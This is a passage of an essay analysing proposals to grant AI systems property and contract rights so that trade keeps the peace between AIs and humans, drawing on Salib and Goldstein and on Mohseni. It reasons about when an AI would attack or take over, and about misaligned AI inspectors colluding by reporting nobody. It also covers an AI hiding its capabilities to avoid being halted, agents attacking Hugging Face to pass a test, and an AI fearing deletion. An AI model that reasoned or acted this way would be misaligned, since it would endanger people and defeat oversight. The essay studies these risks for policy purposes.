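Impatience could weaken Salib and Goldstein's argument more than they suggest. They leave it out, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each sale is worth 1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series of sales is worth only 300, and the AI should attack. For the series to be worth 5,000, each sale must lose less than 0.06% of its value. An AI that makes thousands of sales a day could easily meet this condition, but one that makes a single sale a day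 would have to value a sale a year from now at more than 80% of a sale today. The same reasoning applies to trust. If there is a 1% chance at each sale that humans will cancel the AI's rights, the AI can again expect only about 300.

The argument also requires that nobody knows when trade will end. If both sides knew the date, each would plan to attack on the last day. Each would then want to attack a day earlier to strike first, and so on back to the present. An AI that could see that humans were running out of useful things to sell would be in a similar position, though it might not know the exact date.

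An AI's partial dependence on humans may not be enough to keep the peace either. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post that extends Salib and Goldstein's model, describes a scenario in which an AI helps to run supply chains and power grids while humans still run the power stations and data centres. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side, but the AI can get 4,000 by attacking peaceful humans. Humans would prefer peace, since they would get only 3,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, but they can see that the AI will attack, so they attack too. In another version, the AI relies heavily on human labour. Peace is worth 4,000 to each side, and the AI would get only 3,000 by attacking, so peace can hold.

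### What would humans have to sell?

An AI might keep trading with humans even after it can do every job better than they can. Salib and Goldstein explain this with the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Betty has a comparative advantage in doing taxes because she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on them.

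An AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers could maintain its own computers better than people can, but the work would take computing power it could use to find primes. If computing power were its scarcest resource, it might pay humans to do the maintenance. If energy were scarcest, it would do better to take over the world's power supply, which humans need to live, and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark."

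A comparative advantage doesn't ensure that humans can earn a living. Horses could still pull carts after people had tractors and lorries, but Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. An AI might have some use for human work and still have a better use for the land and energy that keep the workers alive.

### Why trade may not replace alignment

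Mohseni develops this worry into an argument about mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners:

1. Mutualism lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. They are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or it is sufficiently aligned with them.
3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage.
4. So mutualism with increasingly capable AI lasts only while the AI is sufficiently aligned.
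5. AI systems stay sufficiently aligned only while someone reliably penalises the misaligned ones.
6. So mutualism with increasingly capable AI depends on those penalties.

Humans can gain leverage over an AI by supplying something it needs or by being able to hurt it. Mohseni derives the second and fifth steps from a mathematical model but assumes the third.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that humans need a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without human help will give up at most 30% of the resources to keep that help, which is enough. If it would lose only 15%, it will give up at most 15%, so it would not willingly sign any contract that keeps humans as well off as before. If humans could also destroy 10% of its output in a conflict, it would give up to 25%. But if it became ten times as productive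 and humans could do no more damage than before, they could destroy only 1% of its output, and it would give up at most 16%.

These are the most that humans could get, and an AI that bargained hard might give them much less. Many people could offer the same labour, so the AI could get them to undercut each other. Mohseni shows that when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could do well while everyone else became poorer. Salib and Goldstein think trade with AI could make humans immensely wealthy, but they don't consider this guaranteed, and the wealth might go only to those with something scarce to sell.

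When humans have no leverage left, their welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them. In the same example, an AI that no longer needs humans must give human welfare at least 76% of the weight in its decisions if its capability is 10 on the model's scale, and at least 97% if its capability is 100. Mohseni warns that these percentages depend on how we compare human welfare with the AI's goals, so the trend matters more than the figures. The trend assumes that the AI can always make good use of more resources. If its goals could be fully satisfied, less care might be enough.

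Competition among AI systems could remove even that care. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to humans, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems that keep more resources spread faster. If inspectors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 30% of what they have, a misaligned system loses 15% on average, which is less than an aligned system gives away, so the misaligned ones spread faster. Confiscating half would raise the average loss to 25% and stop them. But if AI systems did the inspecting and the misaligned inspectors reported nobody, misaligned systems would take over even with that penalty once they made up more than a fifth of the population.

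Mohseni disagrees with Salib and Goldstein less than it seems. Salib and Goldstein ask whether trade can prevent a war, while Mohseni asks whether the peace would leave humans better off than before AI, so they could all be right about the same agreement. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade fails with an AI powerful enough to need nothing from us, but they think such an AI would have to be nearly omnipotent. This is probably too optimistic, because an AI that still had many uses for more computing power could prefer robots to people if robots took fewer resources to maintain.

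Mohseni's conclusion depends on humans losing their leverage. But AI might keep needing humans for new kinds of work, in which case trade could last. Relying on this would be unwise, because humans would need to find new work as fast as AI learned to do the old.

### Would property make AI systems too powerful?

An AI with a bank account could buy computers to make itself more intelligent, or buy weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a fight with a moderately powerful system is practically certain if it has no rights, so granting it rights can at worst delay the fight. But they recognise that the delay could be harmful, because humans might be able to beat the system at the start but have no chance once it has grown rich.

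Suppose humans have a 60% chance of winning an immediate war. If war is certain without AI rights, and humans would lose any war that followed a period of trade, granting rights improves their chance of survival only if trade has more than a 60% chance of producing lasting peace. If the chance of war without rights is only 50%, humans already have an 80% chance of survival, so trade would need more than an 80% chance of producing lasting peace. Salib and Goldstein's reply is therefore much weaker if their prisoner's dilemma exaggerates the danger of war without rights.

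Salib and Goldstein would limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights they give AI systems. An AI could lose money or its right to trade if it improved itself without human oversight or invested in weapons or political influence. It might have to record how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. Fines would depend on how much an offence helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet hurt anybody. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their affairs fully private.

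Penalties like these work only on an AI that values what it could lose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on a test, and a fine might have meant nothing to them. For a fine to work, the AI also has to remain weak enough for a court to collect it.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest making war more damaging to AIs, for example with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. The system could hurt the AI badly while doing people much less harm. It would give a peaceful AI little reason to strike first, as long as the AI trusted the system not to go off by mistake.

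### Goldstein's other remedies

In his earlier paper on war between AI and humanity, Goldstein favours measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

Better measurement of AI capabilities could keep humans and AIs from disagreeing about who would win a war, which is one reason to limit AI privacy. But even a harmless AI may hide its capabilities to avoid being halted, so Mohseni recommends that a decision to halt AI not depend on capabilities alone.

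A cap on growth would slow the power shift that tempts humans to attack early. It would also preserve the period in which both sides have something to offer. But the cap would have to bind rival developers too, and an AI that wanted to grow might see it as a reason to fight.

Giving AI systems a political voice could protect their other rights, since a government could otherwise tax away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on this. They point out that foreign companies in the United States can enforce contracts without a vote, and that governments seldom tax them so heavily that trade becomes pointless. Letting AI systems vote would be especially risky because they are easy to copy. If every copy had a vote, one system could outvote a country by running enough copies of itself. A seat on a body that hears AI systems' complaints would be safer but would protect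 them less.

### Would humans keep their promises?

An AI might expect humans to trade with it only until they could safely delete it. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans have a selfish reason to keep their word, because deleting the AI would end the benefits of trade. This is a better reason than kindness, but it applies to humans as a whole. A developer might save money by deleting an old model even if the public lost out. The law would have to restrain that developer, and courts would have to enforce an AI's contract against a powerful company.

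Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before any AI was dangerous. People could force a weak AI to work, so paying it would be a costly way to show that they meant to cooperate. Systems built later would then have some evidence that humans kept such promises.

Rights granted to AIs early might be hard to withdraw if they proved to be a mistake, though Salib and Goldstein think people would quickly override them if an AI did something terrible. This makes early rights safer for humans but less valuable to an AI, which could keep every contract and still lose its rights because a different system had attacked somebody. A rule that only the offender and its accomplices lose their rights would be more reassuring, but frightened governments might not follow it, and investigators might struggle to tell which copies had taken part.

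### Where an agreement is most credible

When the AI is weak, the main doubt is whether humans will keep their promise. The developer can delete the system at any time with little loss, and the system can do nothing about it. An agreement at this stage is useful mainly as a signal to later systems.

An agreement is most credible with an AI that people can no longer easily control but that still depends on them. For example, a system might earn money by designing drugs and have copies in several countries, but rely on people to make its chips and run its power stations. A war would put its income, its copies and these supplies at risk. People would lose the drugs and might be defeated. Both sides would therefore benefit from keeping an agreement and risk a war by breaking it.

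The AI's promise becomes doubtful as robots take over the chip factories and power stations, and worthless once the AI can defeat humans with few losses and has no use for them. Salib and Goldstein write that granting rights to AI systems this powerful would make no difference: "We are dead either way." That is too strong, since such a system might care about people or leave them alone, but a contract would give it no reason to do either. If both sides saw this point approaching, they could also stop trusting each other years earlier.

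The range of credible agreements depends more on what an AI still needs from people than on how intelligent it is. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans, and making any binding commitments while humans can still halt its development. If the commitments only work while the AI needs us, people would have to use that time to learn how to build AI systems that would treat humans well even when they gain nothing from it.
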